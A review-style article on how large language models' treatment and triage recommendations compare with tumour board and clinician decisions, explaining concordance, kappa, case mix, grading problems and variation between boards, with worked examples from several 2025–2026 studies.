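# Large language models in tumour boards, emergency triage and specialist decisions: what comparisons with physicians can and cannot show

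## Which decisions are at issue, and what part does a language model play in them?

Large language models, best known through ChatGPT, learn from very large amounts of text and write answers to questions in ordinary language. In medicine they are a new form of clinical decision support, software that advises a clinician about a particular patient but leaves the decision to the clinician. Since 2023 researchers have published hundreds of comparisons of the models' recommendations with the decisions of physicians or nurses. Most concern one of three decisions: the treatment plan that a group of cancer specialists agrees on in a meeting (the tumour board), the urgency rating that a nurse gives a patient on arrival at an emergency department (triage), and the diagnosis or treatment that a single specialist decides on in a clinic or on a ward.

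Many physicians already use these models at work. A study published in *JAMA* in October 2026 counted the US users of OpenEvidence, a platform on which a language model answers clinical questions. According to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, monthly active users, including nurse practitioners and physician assistants, rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and 51.9% of queries concerned clinical decisions. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* reports that 556,200 physicians used the platform at some point in that period, and that OpenEvidence supplied the data and employs three of the study's co-authors. These figures don't show how often an answer changed what a user did. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, which covers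 AI of every kind, 72% of physicians had at least one application in their practice, but only 17% used one to assist with diagnosis.

### A cancer patient at the tumour board

Ruth Keller, an invented patient, is 71 and has found a lump in her breast. A scan shows a tumour three centimetres across, and a biopsy shows that the cancer has large amounts of HER2, a protein that effective drugs can target. Cancer cells have reached a lymph node in her armpit. Her surgeon could operate next week, or she could first have several months of chemotherapy and HER2-blocking drugs to shrink the tumour. Some of these drugs can weaken the heart, and Mrs Keller had a heart attack four years ago.

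Her hospital takes such cases to its tumour board. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* (Konzmann, Henkel and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual members as specialists in surgery, medical oncology (cancer drugs), radiation oncology, pathology and radiology. Before the meeting, a junior doctor goes through Mrs Keller's record and writes half a page giving her age, the findings, the stage of the cancer, her earlier illnesses and the question for the board. At the meeting, the surgeon presents her case, the radiologist shows the images and the pathologist reports the biopsy. The medical oncologist argues for drugs first and asks how well Mrs Keller's heart pumps, which nobody present knows. The board therefore recommends an ultrasound of the heart and, if the result is good enough, drugs followed by surgery. Somebody types this recommendation into her record in two lines.

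The decision comes later, when Mrs Keller's oncologist explains the recommendation to her and learns that she looks after a husband with dementia and cannot face months of infusions. She wants the operation first, and she keeps to that choice after the oncologist tells her what she may be giving up. The surgeon operates, and the two lines in the record remain unchanged.

Molecular tumour boards do similar work for patients whose treatment may depend on mutations in the tumour. Berman (2025), in *Retrieval Augmented Therapy Suggestion for Molecular Tumor Boards*, describes how members usually review a list of patients and their histories beforehand, propose drugs at the meeting, agree on a recommendation and pass it to the treating physician. Much of the work is searching databases of mutations and papers by hand. Berman cites a 2020 global analysis in which the molecular testing and the discussion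 together took a median of 38.4 days, which partly explains why hospitals want software to help.

### An emergency patient at triage

Tomás Duarte, another invented patient, is 44 and walks into a crowded emergency department with a cough and four days of fever. A triage nurse has to decide how urgently he needs care. In the United States she would almost certainly use the Emergency Severity Index, a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), which describes the current version, version 5, reports that 94% of US emergency departments use the index. The nurse works through its four questions in a fixed order.

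She first asks whether the patient needs an immediate lifesaving intervention, such as help with breathing, a shock from a defibrillator or an injection of adrenaline. If so, he is level 1 and she stops there. Mr Duarte is talking and breathing on his own, so she then asks whether his situation is high-risk, whether he is newly confused, and whether he is in severe pain or distress. A yes to any of these normally means level 2. The handbook's examples of level 2 include a patient who has active chest pain that suggests a heart attack but does not need an immediate lifesaving intervention.

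Mr Duarte seems to have nothing of the sort. For patients like him, the level depends on how many different kinds of resource the department will use before it can admit them or send them home. Patients who need two or more kinds are level 3, those who need one are level 4, and those who need none are level 5. Two blood tests count as one resource because both are laboratory work, while a blood test and a chest X-ray count as two. Tablets, a tetanus injection and crutches do not count. Mr Duarte will need blood tests and an X-ray, so he is level 3.

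The nurse checks the vital signs last. In an adult, a heart rate above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute or a blood oxygen saturation below 92% should make her reconsider the level. Mr Duarte's heart rate is 118 and he is taking 26 breaths a minute, so she moves him from level 3 to level 2. If she had left him at level 3 and an expert panel had later judged him a level 2, a study would record under-triage; the opposite mistake is over-triage.

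The triage level is supposed to reflect only the patient's risk, but the Emergency Nurses Association warns that colleagues sometimes press the triage nurse to lower a rating because the department is full. It also cites research in which staff assigned the right level only 59% of the time. A model's score on the same task should be compared with that figure.

A single specialist's decision follows a less fixed procedure than a tumour board or emergency triage. A physician weighs the findings and, when unsure, asks a colleague. If no colleague is available, the physician can ask a model instead. Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, interviewed 17 German physicians training in general practice. One said that in hospital you simply call the senior physician, but alone in a practice you are more inclined to ask the AI.

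### What a model receives and what it returns

In a typical study, a researcher pastes a case summary into the model with an instruction and a question, and gets back a recommendation with some reasons. The summary may be a full case narrative, a structured list of findings or just a few facts. Berman gave the model Llama-2-7b-chat a diagnosis, one gene mutation and the question "What is the best therapy treatment for this patient?", plus a request for sources. The query did not include the patient's age or any earlier treatments.

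Even a full narrative gives a model only text. Some models accept images, but Konzmann and colleagues report that written reports have limited tumour board studies because they lack the detail surgeons need to plan an operation. For Mrs Keller, the model would receive the radiologist's sentence about the tumour but not the scan. Text leaves out even more at triage. The Emergency Nurses Association points out that a patient's appearance, effort of breathing, pulse and skin may be all a nurse needs to recognise someone who requires immediate rescue. A text-only model receives this information only if someone has noticed it and typed it in. By then a clinician has already done part of the work, as when a junior doctor writes "heart attack four years ago" into a breast cancer summary and so picks out one of the facts on which the decision depends.

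The same question can also get different answers on different runs. A model produces text one word or part of a word at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next piece, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. If "surgery" has a probability of 0.55 and "chemotherapy" 0.40 at the start of the recommendation, one run may begin with surgery and the next with chemotherapy, and the rest of the text will follow from that word. Researchers can reduce the randomness but not always remove it, and a repeatable answer may still be wrong. Because answers can vary, Berman put every query to the model twice. The number of articles cited ranged from 1 to 12 across the 40 responses. Researchers who ask each question only once therefore see just one of the answers the model could have given.

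Retrieval augmentation gives the model documents to answer from, in addition to what it learned in training. In Berman's system, a program first searches PubMed, the public index of medical papers, for the cancer type and the mutation. It converts the question and the papers it finds into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar content. It then gives the model the question and the closest matches, and the model writes an answer with citations. Much of the attraction is that clinicians can check those citations. They need to, because about three quarters of the references in Berman's test were real PubMed articles, correctly cited, but 17% did not exist. Berman used Llama-2-7b-chat, a small model from 2023, so the rate is weak evidence about current products. The cause is more general, though, since a model given the right papers can still answer from its training. *The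 arc of uncertainty across clinicians’ interactions with AI* counts OpenEvidence among the clinical tools that use retrieval, and distinguishes them from general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT.

### Six roles for a model

A model's answer can enter a decision at several points, and how much people have to trust it depends on where it enters. The roles below all concern the same decision and are listed from the least trust required to the most.

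1. Silent comparison. The model runs on the case, but the people who decide never see the output. Researchers compare the two afterwards, and a wrong answer harms nobody. Most tumour board studies do this with old cases. A silent trial does it with live ones.
2. Second opinion, after the clinician has decided. Mrs Keller's oncologist settles on a plan and then asks the model whether she has missed anything. Nine of the 17 trainees whom Dreher and colleagues interviewed described using a model to check a view they had already formed.
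3. First opinion, before the clinician has decided. Now the clinician's thinking starts from the model's answer, with no independent view to hold against it. This gives more room for automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation over one's own evidence or judgement. Fourteen of the trainees used a model as a source of ideas, which amounts to this role whenever they had no view of their own yet.
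4. Alert on a suspected error. The model checks records in the background and interrupts only when something looks wrong, for example an order for HER2-blocking drugs without a heart ultrasound. Clinicians may come to take the absence of an alert as reassurance, so an error that the model misses can do more damage than it would have done without the system.
5. Draft for sign-off. The model writes the recommendation or proposes the triage level, and a clinician corrects and signs it. The clinician has to spot what is missing from a text that already looks finished.
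6. Decision without review. The model's rating sets Mr Duarte's place in the queue and nobody looks at it first.

The order is approximate. An alert about a simple dosing limit may call for less trust than a first opinion on a rare sarcoma. Alerts and drafts also work best when the model is inside the hospital's record system, which is becoming common. *Clinician Use of a General-Purpose Large Language Model in Hospital Medicine* cites a national survey in which 31.5% of US nonfederal acute care hospitals reported generative AI integrated with the electronic record. That figure covers all uses of generative AI, including paperwork.

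### The vocabulary of the studies

Any comparison needs a reference standard, the answer that counts as correct. For Mrs Keller, it would usually be the board's recommendation. Konzmann and colleagues reviewed 31 tumour board studies, 29 of which compared the model's answers with the board's decisions. A study can also use a guideline, an expert panel or the later course of the illness. The choice of standard can determine whether a model is judged correct. If a model recommended surgery first for Mrs Keller, its answer would contradict the board's recommendation but match what she and her oncologist decided.

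Concordance is the share of cases in which the model's recommendation matches the reference standard. Some matches would occur by chance, and the kappa statistic corrects for that. Researchers also have to decide what counts as a match. If a model recommended drugs first for Mrs Keller but left out the heart ultrasound, one researcher might score this as a match and another as a dangerous omission.

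A vignette is a written case description that stands in for a live patient. It might begin "A 44-year-old man presents with four days of fever and cough", then give his vital signs and end with a question. Its author has already decided which facts to include, whereas the nurse facing Mr Duarte had to find them. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) object that evaluations of clinical AI tools largely use hypothetical or exam-style questions. They built their test from 620 real queries that physicians in 30 specialties had typed into OpenEvidence.

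Studies also differ in the outcomes they measure. A process outcome concerns the quality of the decision or the record, such as whether Mrs Keller's plan included the heart ultrasound. A patient outcome concerns what happened to her, such as whether the cancer came back. Process outcomes are quicker to collect, and a study can score them even for a recommendation that nobody followed. Patient outcomes are harder to get from old cases, because those patients have already had the treatment that they and their doctors chose. If the model recommended something else, nobody can observe how they would have fared on it.

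## How often do models recommend what a tumour board recommends?

Most tumour board studies measure concordance with the board's decision. *The utility of large language models in oncological multidisciplinary team meetings* (Prabhakaran, Bell and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 34 publications covering 3,513 real patients and found concordance between 16% and 100%. Concordance was highest in prostate cancer studies where researchers had told the model to use international guidelines. A third of the publications had a high level of bias. The reviewers also report that models recommended too much treatment for frail patients and occasionally made life-threatening recommendations.

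Konzmann and colleagues reviewed much of the same research, so the 3,845 cases in their 31 studies probably include many of the same patients. They report agreement of up to 94% in standard breast cancer cases and 93% in prostate cancer, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4 family. For brain tumours, ChatGPT-4 agreed with experts on clear-cut cases but tended to recommend treatment in uncertain ones, where doctors might have chosen to monitor an elderly or frail patient. For sarcomas, a varied group of rare tumours, even Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 often disagreed with the consensus of specialist centres. Konzmann and colleagues call this fall in agreement as cases get harder a complexity gradient.

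Agreement with the tumour board ranged from 16% to 94% in the 11 breast cancer studies alone, almost as wide a spread as across all cancers, so something other than the type of cancer must affect agreement. It is also hard to tell how much the disagreements mattered, because only four of the 31 studies systematically separated serious ones from trivial ones. Only nine studies asked the model the same question more than once. In one study of 362 breast cancer patients, just 32% of ChatGPT's responses were fully consistent across repeats.

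Most of the very low rates come from early models such as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, and from small samples. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026) lists 15 language-model studies from that period, eight of which had 20 patients or fewer.

Wu and colleagues also reviewed older decision-support systems, which provide a useful comparison. Programs that follow a guideline's decision tree often agreed with boards in more than 90% of cases. One such program, EasyOncology, reached 93.6% in 1,873 German prostate cancer patients, or 99% if options it listed only "for consideration" count as matches. Agreement ranged from 23% to 96% for IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked treatments using US guidelines and the advice of specialists in New York. The rate depended partly on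 whether the local hospital could offer what Watson recommended. Systems without a language model can therefore also reach high agreement rates. The advantage of language models is that they can work from ordinary clinical text, without anyone first having to convert it into a form.

### What an overall rate can hide

*Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making* (Farzaliyeva, Ramazanoglu and colleagues, 2026) tested two Google models on 300 colorectal cancer cases from the board of a university hospital in Turkey. Both models received the same information that the board had seen. Gemini 2.5, a general-purpose model, also received the US National Cancer Institute's treatment guidelines in every prompt. MedGemma 27B, a smaller model that Google trained on medical data, did not, partly because the hospital's computers could not handle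 such a long prompt.

The researchers sorted every recommendation into six kinds of treatment. Gemini chose the same kind as the board in 85.0% of cases (kappa 0.79). MedGemma did so in 70.3% (kappa 0.57) with its randomness turned down to the minimum, and slightly more often at a higher setting. The counts behind those two percentages are more informative:

| Board's recommendation | Patients | Gemini 2.5 agreed | MedGemma 27B agreed |
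|---|---|---|---|
| Chemotherapy before or after surgery | 126 | 108 | 117 |
| Active surveillance | 84 | 75 | 33 |
| Chemoradiotherapy before or after surgery | 33 | 25 | 23 |
| Palliative chemotherapy | 28 | 26 | 20 |
| Further tests | 20 | 18 | 17 |
| Surgery or another procedure | 9 | 3 | 1 |

MedGemma beat Gemini in the largest group, but only because it recommended chemotherapy so often. It also recommended chemotherapy before or after surgery for 49 of the 84 patients whom the board wanted to monitor without treatment. Gemini did poorly with the nine patients whom the board sent for an operation or another procedure, proposing palliative chemotherapy for six of them. These nine patients were 3% of the sample, so disagreeing with the board on all of them would have lowered Gemini's overall agreement by only three percentage points.

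Two senior members of the board then read the full recommendations, including drug regimens, without knowing which model had written them. Gemini's rate of full agreement was 81.7%, close to its earlier score, while MedGemma's fell to 57.0%. The two readers classed 7 of Gemini's recommendations and 37 of MedGemma's as harmful. However, they were comparing the recommendations with their own board's decisions, which may have favoured answers that resembled their own thinking. It is also unclear from the study whether Gemini did better because it was the stronger model or because it had the guidelines.

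Surgeons can remove some pancreatic tumours straight away, while others have already spread too far for surgery. Some patients fall in between and may benefit from chemotherapy first, in the hope that an operation can follow. In *AI-assisted tumor board decision-making in pancreatic oncology*, Mergen, Busch and colleagues (2026) gave Meta's Llama 3.3 70B the free-text records of 42 newly diagnosed patients and asked it to choose between surgery, chemotherapy first and palliative treatment. Of the four prompting strategies they tried, the two best were an elaborate instruction without examples and an instruction to reason step by step. With each of these, the model's choice matched the board's in 78.6% of cases.

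Yet with both of these strategies, the model missed all seven patients for whom the board had chosen chemotherapy first, and put most of them in the palliative group. Its overall accuracy was still respectable because 33 of its 42 answers were right, which means it must have been right about 33 of the other 35 patients. A prompt with worked examples led to the opposite error. The model identified all three patients in the chemotherapy-first group among the 30 cases left for testing, but wrongly added 12 others, and overall accuracy fell to 57%. These numbers are very small, but a patient in this group who receives palliative treatment loses the chance of an operation that might cure the disease.

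Results from a second pancreatic study look far more favourable. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Versus Multidisciplinary Team*, compared a chatbot labelled ChatGPT-5.2 with the board of a Chinese hospital, using five broad categories of initial treatment. The two agreed in 119 of 125 cases (95.2%), including all 38 patients with borderline tumours. Surgeons may be able to remove these tumours, but patients often receive drugs first, so this group is close to the one that Llama missed.

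A newer model may well explain part of the difference, but Liu and colleagues also gave theirs complete, structured summaries, whereas Llama was given free-text reports. Their analysis left out 144 of the 269 cases their hospital's board had discussed, and they have no record of why. If those were the incomplete or ambiguous cases, the rate overstates how often the model would agree with the board. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and call 95.2% an upper bound. They also point out that the stage of a pancreatic cancer, and whether a surgeon can remove it, largely determine the broad direction of treatment. They did not test whether a simple decision tree would have scored as well, though it might have, given how such programs have performed in other cancers.

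### Two models, the same patients

Agreement with the board can vary widely between models. *Large Language Models for Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making in Primary Liver Tumors* (Palzer, Genchev and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both released in early 2026, on the board registration forms of 100 patients in Aachen. Half the patients had bile duct cancer and half had hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common cancer that starts in the liver. GPT-5.4 agreed with the board in 80% of the bile duct cases and 66% of the hepatocellular ones. Claude agreed in 56% and 38%.

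Much of that gap comes from Claude's requests for further tests. In the 50 bile duct cases, the board asked for more tests before deciding on treatment in 3, GPT-5.4 in 5 and Claude in 22. For 19 of these patients, the diagnosis was based on scans and clinical findings, without a tissue sample to confirm it, so some of Claude's requests may have been sensible. The scoring still counts them as disagreements, just like recommending the wrong treatment. Palzer and colleagues suggest that the two companies' training methods made Claude more cautious, but they didn't test this. They also entered all the cases one after another in a single chat, so earlier patients may have influenced the answers about later ones.

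The models again had difficulty with chemotherapy before surgery. Each model matched the board in only two of six bile duct cases, and GPT-5.4 recommended palliative treatment in three of the other four.

In another four bile duct cases, the board recommended surgery and GPT-5.4 did not. Surgeons removed the whole tumour in two of these patients, who were alive when the study appeared. In the other two, they found during the operation that they could not remove it, and both patients have since died. The board was arguably right in the first two cases and the model in the other two, though nobody knows how any of the patients would have done on the other plan.

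### When the answer is partly right

Some researchers count partial matches separately. A blinded study in Hyderabad, run alongside a hospital tumour board's work, compared ChatGPT with the board on 106 patients with cancers at 21 different sites. According to ESMO Daily Reporter's *Is artificial intelligence a reliable partner for multidisciplinary tumour boards?*, ChatGPT fully agreed with the board on the main question in 54.7% of cases, partially agreed in 33% and disagreed in 12.3%. The agreement rate is therefore 55% if only full matches count, or 88% if partial matches count too. The investigators gave partial matches half marks, which produced a score of 71%.

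In the third of cases where the recommendations partly matched, assessors preferred ChatGPT's version more often than the board's (19.8% versus 13.2% of all cases). ChatGPT fully agreed with the board in 84.6% of decisions about the aim of treatment, such as whether to try for a cure, and agreed least on the choice of drugs and on further tests. The report gives the model only as "GPT-4 or GPT-5", which were released more than two years apart, so the result can't serve as a measure of either.

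Babic, Umihanic and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical evaluation of large language model recommendations in melanoma*, rated agreement with the board on a scale instead of scoring each recommendation as a match or a mismatch. They used the cases of 151 newly diagnosed patients from a board in Tuzla, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and gave the models the melanoma guidelines for the year of each patient's diagnosis. Four oncologists, three of them from outside the hospital, rated how far they agreed that each recommendation matched the board's, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree), without knowing which model had written it. ChatGPT-5 Thinking averaged 3.30, ChatGPT-4o 3.26, Gemini 2.5 Pro 3.13 and DeepSeek-V3.2 3.04.

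The models differed more in their share of poor ratings than in those averages. About 6% of the ratings for the two ChatGPT versions were a 1 or a 2, compared with 19% for Gemini and 21% for DeepSeek. For a tool that clinicians might consult every week, the share of poor ratings matters more than the average. Babic and colleagues attribute the low ratings mainly to missing detail, and found no recommendation that was clearly invented or that contradicted the patient's data.

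These were also fairly easy cases. The board recommended surgery alone for 67.6% of the patients, so always answering "surgery alone" would have matched the board about two times in three. Nearly half the patients had only one realistic option. The sample prompt that Babic and colleagues publish lists the operations the patient had already undergone, which may have given away part of the answer. Some of the raters' disagreements were not strictly medical. Oncologists whose hospitals had limited access to immunotherapy tended to give lower marks for practicality when a model recommended it.

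### Molecular tumour boards

A molecular tumour board decides which mutation to target, rather than which kind of treatment to give. Between July 2025 and January 2026, researchers in India gave cases from a national molecular tumour board to the then-current versions of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Gemini and DeepSeek, running each case twice on each system. Of 108 cases, 80 were suitable for comparison. The researchers excluded cases in which the board had found no predominant molecular pathway, which probably removed some of the hardest ones.

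The four systems agreed with the board in 88%, 83%, 74% and 55% of cases. Agreement rose with the strength of the published evidence. Depending on the system, between 4% and 21% of cases gave no usable result, either because the researchers could not extract an answer or because the two runs did not match. The researchers also classed between 36% and 49% of the citations as hallucinations, or invented content. Berman found a lower rate, 17%, with a small model from 2023, although the two studies may have counted differently.

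### When experts grade the answers

Counting how often a model matches the board's decisions cannot show that the model did better, because every departure from those decisions counts as a mistake. Some researchers have therefore asked outside experts to grade both. In *Evaluating Large Reasoning Models Versus Human Multidisciplinary Teams in Lung Cancer Decision-Making* (Viculin, Vrdoljak and colleagues, 2026), the graders gave GPT-5-Thinking higher marks than a working lung cancer board.

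The study used 100 consecutive cases from the University Hospital of Split in Croatia. The models, GPT-5-Thinking and DeepSeek-v3-r1, received the documents prepared for the meeting, with names and the board's conclusion removed. These included full radiology and pathology reports, free-text histories, and findings that were sometimes incomplete or out of order. Each model answered once per case, with advice on further scans, further pathology and treatment. For the second 50 cases, the board's members knew that somebody would later compare their decisions with a model's, but their grades barely changed.

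Two lung cancer specialists from other hospitals graded the board's decision and the two models' answers, all unlabelled, on a scale from 1 to 5. They scored them separately, then settled their differences by discussion. GPT-5-Thinking averaged 4.90 against the board's 4.14 in the first 50 cases, and 4.79 against 4.34 in the second 50. DeepSeek also scored higher than the board, but its lead in the second 50 cases was small enough to be due to chance.

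Even with the labels removed, a specialist who has sat on tumour boards could probably tell a model's answer from a board's own record. The models had instructions to write in fixed sections, including a case summary and points for discussion, and GPT-5-Thinking's answers were about 1,400 tokens (words or parts of words) long. Viculin and colleagues suggest that a checklist-like answer may earn high marks on this kind of scale.

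The comparison also suffers from a ceiling effect. The maximum grade was 5, and nearly all of GPT-5-Thinking's answers scored close to it. Grades that cluster at the top cannot separate an adequate answer from an excellent one, and the average then depends on the few answers that lost marks. The effect matters more here because the board received one overall grade, while each model's grade was the mean of its marks for scans, pathology and treatment. In the second 50 cases, GPT-5-Thinking scored 4.94 for its advice on scans and 4.96 for pathology, but 4.46 for treatment, so most of its lead over the board's 4.34 disappears when only treatment is compared. In the first 50 cases, its treatment score was still clearly higher than the board's grade, at 4.82 against 4.14. DeepSeek's treatment scores, 4.18 and 4.20, were about level with the board's grades in both halves.

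The graders disagreed most about the board's decisions. Before their discussion, they gave the same grade in only 31% of cases, with a weighted kappa of 0.17, barely better than chance. One grader was also much stricter, with a published average of 3.30 against the other's 4.26. The confidence interval printed with the lower figure doesn't fit it, so the exact gap is uncertain. A gap of that size is larger than the one reported between the model and the board.

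The average also gives little information about the worst answers. GPT-5-Thinking had 3 answers that scored 2 or less for treatment or usefulness, and DeepSeek had 16. In one case, a model recommended the immunotherapy drug nivolumab for a patient with an aortic aneurysm and a blood clot in a major vessel, without discussing the risk. In another, a model recommended a regimen suited to a slow-growing tumour for a patient whose tumour was aggressive. Viculin and colleagues analysed only the models' failures in this way, so there is no matching count for the board.

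Graders agreed more closely in a smaller study of head and neck cancer. Researchers built 14 synthetic cases from real tumour board encounters and collected five recommendations per case, one from a human expert and two each from GPT-4 and GPT-5, with and without retrieval augmentation. Eight head and neck cancer surgeons, blinded to the source, scored the recommendations from 1 to 5 for appropriateness, clarity, specificity and feasibility. Their scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.73 to 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.17 for the lung specialists' grades of the board.

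The versions with retrieval had the highest average scores. Some of their leads over the expert in appropriateness and clarity were statistically significant but modest, and clarity depends partly on writing skill. The grades are more trustworthy than those in the lung study, but the comparison was easier for the models. The cases were vignettes with the relevant facts already picked out, and the models were compared with a single expert who had no radiologist or pathologist to consult.

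### Recurring patterns and rival explanations

Across these studies, agreement is highest where the findings leave few treatment choices, as with most of the melanoma patients. Agreement does not vary consistently with cancer stage. Gemini disagreed with the colorectal board more often in stage IV and recurrent disease. MedGemma disagreed more often in stage II, probably because boards often prefer to watch these patients, while MedGemma tended to recommend chemotherapy. In the Chinese pancreatic study, ChatGPT matched the board on every patient whose cancer had spread.

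Agreement seems to be lower for rare cancers. The usual example is a sarcoma study in which models matched the reference recommendation in only 20% to 60% of cases, but that reference was the most frequent recommendation among 21 specialist centres, not the decision of one board. The way agreement was measured may also partly explain the results in Aachen, where GPT-5.4's agreement rate was 14 percentage points lower for hepatocellular carcinoma than for bile duct cancer. The board's decisions fell into nine categories for hepatocellular carcinoma and six for bile duct cancer, so the model had more wrong categories to choose from. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, differed less (0.60 and 0.69). A registry study of more than 13,000 patients with hepatocellular carcinoma, discussed in the next section, found agreement of about a third or less with older models.

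Access to guidelines probably helps, though perhaps less than the colorectal results suggest. The fairest test compares the same model with and without guidelines. Konzmann and colleagues describe one such comparison, in which Claude-2 scored 89% with US guidelines in its prompt and 86% without them. GPT-4 scored 78% in the same study, so the choice of model mattered more than the guidelines.

The level of detail has the clearest effect on agreement, because one study changed only the question, keeping the same patients and model. Babic and colleagues cite this study, which compared ChatGPT-5 with board decisions for 179 people with stage II colon cancer. The two agreed in 91.1% of cases on whether to give chemotherapy after surgery or only observe, but in 70.4% on the full recommendation. That 21-point drop is larger than many of the differences between cancers or models that other studies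 report.

Konzmann and colleagues also found that agreement was higher in studies that had selected simpler patients, such as those with early or untreated tumours. Fewer than half of their 31 studies tested a realistic mix of patients. They think this pattern still needs confirmation, because the studies also differed in models, prompts and scoring. Confirming it would require testing easy and hard cases with the same model, prompt and definition of a match.

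## What does agreement with a tumour board prove?

A model can agree with a tumour board in most cases without being able to help it decide, although researchers often take high agreement as a sign that it could. The model may have repeated the board's most common answer, or worked from a case summary in which the question was already settled. The board may also have been wrong. A few dangerous disagreements can go unnoticed when the overall rate is high, and the rate does not show how patients would have fared on the model's advice.

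### Chance and a lopsided case mix

*Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* (Jo, Chong and colleagues, 2026) compared four models with the tumour board of a South Korean hospital. The models were given the cases of 107 patients with cancers of the bile ducts, gallbladder or pancreas, all of which the board had discussed within one year. They had to choose between surgery, chemotherapy, radiotherapy, surveillance and further tests. GPT-4o's first answer matched the board's decision for 78 patients (72.9%), GPT-5.2's for 73, Gemini 3 Pro's for 72 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's for 52.

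The board recommended chemotherapy for 77 of the 107 patients. A program that answered "chemotherapy" for every patient would therefore have agreed with the board in 72.0% of cases, more often than three of the four models and in only one fewer case than GPT-4o.

Kappa exposes this kind of empty agreement. The formula is:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the rate we would expect if the board and the model each kept their usual mix of recommendations but assigned them to patients at random. It is the sum, across all treatments, of the board's share of recommendations for each treatment multiplied by the model's share. The program that always prints "chemotherapy" has a share of 1 for chemotherapy and 0 for everything else, so its chance agreement is 0.72 × 1 = 0.72. Its observed agreement is also 0.72, so its kappa is 0.

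Kappa can be low even for a model that varies its answers, as a simplified example with invented results shows. Suppose the only options are chemotherapy and surgery, and the board recommends chemotherapy for 72 of 100 patients and surgery for 28. The model recommends each treatment as often as the board does, though not always for the same people, and agrees with the board on 66 patients. Chance agreement is 0.72 × 0.72 + 0.28 × 0.28, or about 0.60, so kappa is about 0.16. The model's 66% agreement would be only slightly better than assigning the same recommendations to patients at random.

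The kappas that Jo and colleagues calculated were mostly higher than that. They also put every case to each model four times, in separate sessions, which makes it possible to compare the first answer with the most frequent one:

| Model | First answer: agreement (kappa) | Most frequent answer: agreement (kappa) | Repeat answers that differed from the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.9% (0.434) | 69.3% (0.335) | 30.2% |
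| GPT-5.2 | 68.2% (0.369) | 68.0% (0.306) | 22.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.3% (0.286) | 74.5% (0.434) | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.6% (0.115) | 66.3% (0.356) | 28.0% |

GPT-4o's first answers matched the board's about as often as answering "chemotherapy" for every patient would have. Its kappa was still well above zero because it identified some of the board's surgical patients. Only one set of whole numbers fits the published accuracy score for surgery, and it implies that GPT-4o recommended surgery for 13 of the 25 patients for whom the board chose it, and for 12 others. All four models scored lower on surgery than on chemotherapy, and Jo and colleagues consider surgery the most consequential decision.

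The ranking of the models also depended on whether the comparison used only first answers or all four rounds. GPT-4o led on first answers, but over all four rounds it agreed with the board in 64.3% of cases on average, compared with 72.4% for Gemini.

### Boards disagree with one another

If several boards see the same patient and recommend different treatments, a model's agreement with one of them is weak evidence that the model is right. In *The sarcoma ring trial*, Roohani, Handtke and colleagues (2025) sent five sarcoma cases, with the original scans, to the boards of 21 specialist centres in Germany and Austria. In the median case, 33.3% of centres chose the most popular plan. For a tumour behind a man's knee, the 21 boards recommended 18 different plans, one of which was amputation.

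Some of those differences were small. When Roohani and colleagues ignored whether drugs and radiation came before or after surgery, and whether the plan included heat treatment, median agreement rose to 47.6%. Yet the boards rated the consensus among their own members at an average of 9.5 on a scale of 1 to 10. Strong consensus within one board evidently does not guarantee that another hospital would decide the same way.

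Roohani and colleagues also describe a British study in which 12 centres assessed 21 patients with sarcomas at the back of the abdomen. For 11 of those patients, some centres recommended surgery aimed at a cure while others recommended palliative care.

In the sarcoma study, models matched the most frequent recommendation of 21 specialist centres in only 20% to 60% of cases. If that recommendation came from this ring trial, as the number of centres suggests, the centres themselves would have matched it about 34% of the time, on average, at the most detailed level, and the models' results would not look poor by comparison.

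Lung cancer boards differ from one another too. For *Variation Between Multidisciplinary Tumor Boards in Clinical Staging and Treatment Recommendations*, Hoeijmakers, Heineman and colleagues (2020) asked 11 Dutch boards to discuss the same 10 patients at their weekly meetings. On average, a pair of boards agreed on the treatment in 57.3% of cases. For a 66-year-old man with a 10-centimetre tumour, six boards wanted drugs or radiotherapy before considering an operation, and five recommended surgery without either.

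The kappa for those treatment decisions was 0.43, almost exactly GPT-4o's figure in the South Korean study. This is not evidence that GPT-4o agrees with a board as well as boards agree with each other, because the two studies calculated chance agreement differently. Hoeijmakers and colleagues treated every option as equally likely by chance. With four options, chance agreement is 25%, and (0.573 − 0.25) / 0.75 gives 0.43. Jo and colleagues used the actual frequencies, which make chance agreement much higher when one treatment dominates. Hoeijmakers and colleagues also chose difficult cases, so boards probably agree more often on routine ones.

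Models also seem more likely to disagree with a board when its members disagree with each other. In the South Korean study, all four models' first answers differed from the board's decision for 17 patients. The odds of this were about ten times higher when the board had recorded low agreement among its members, although only seven patients were in that group and the estimate is very imprecise. It never happened with the 31 patients whose tumours surgeons clearly could not remove. At least some of the disagreements between the models and the board therefore occurred in cases where specialists would disagree among themselves.

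### Comparing both with a guideline

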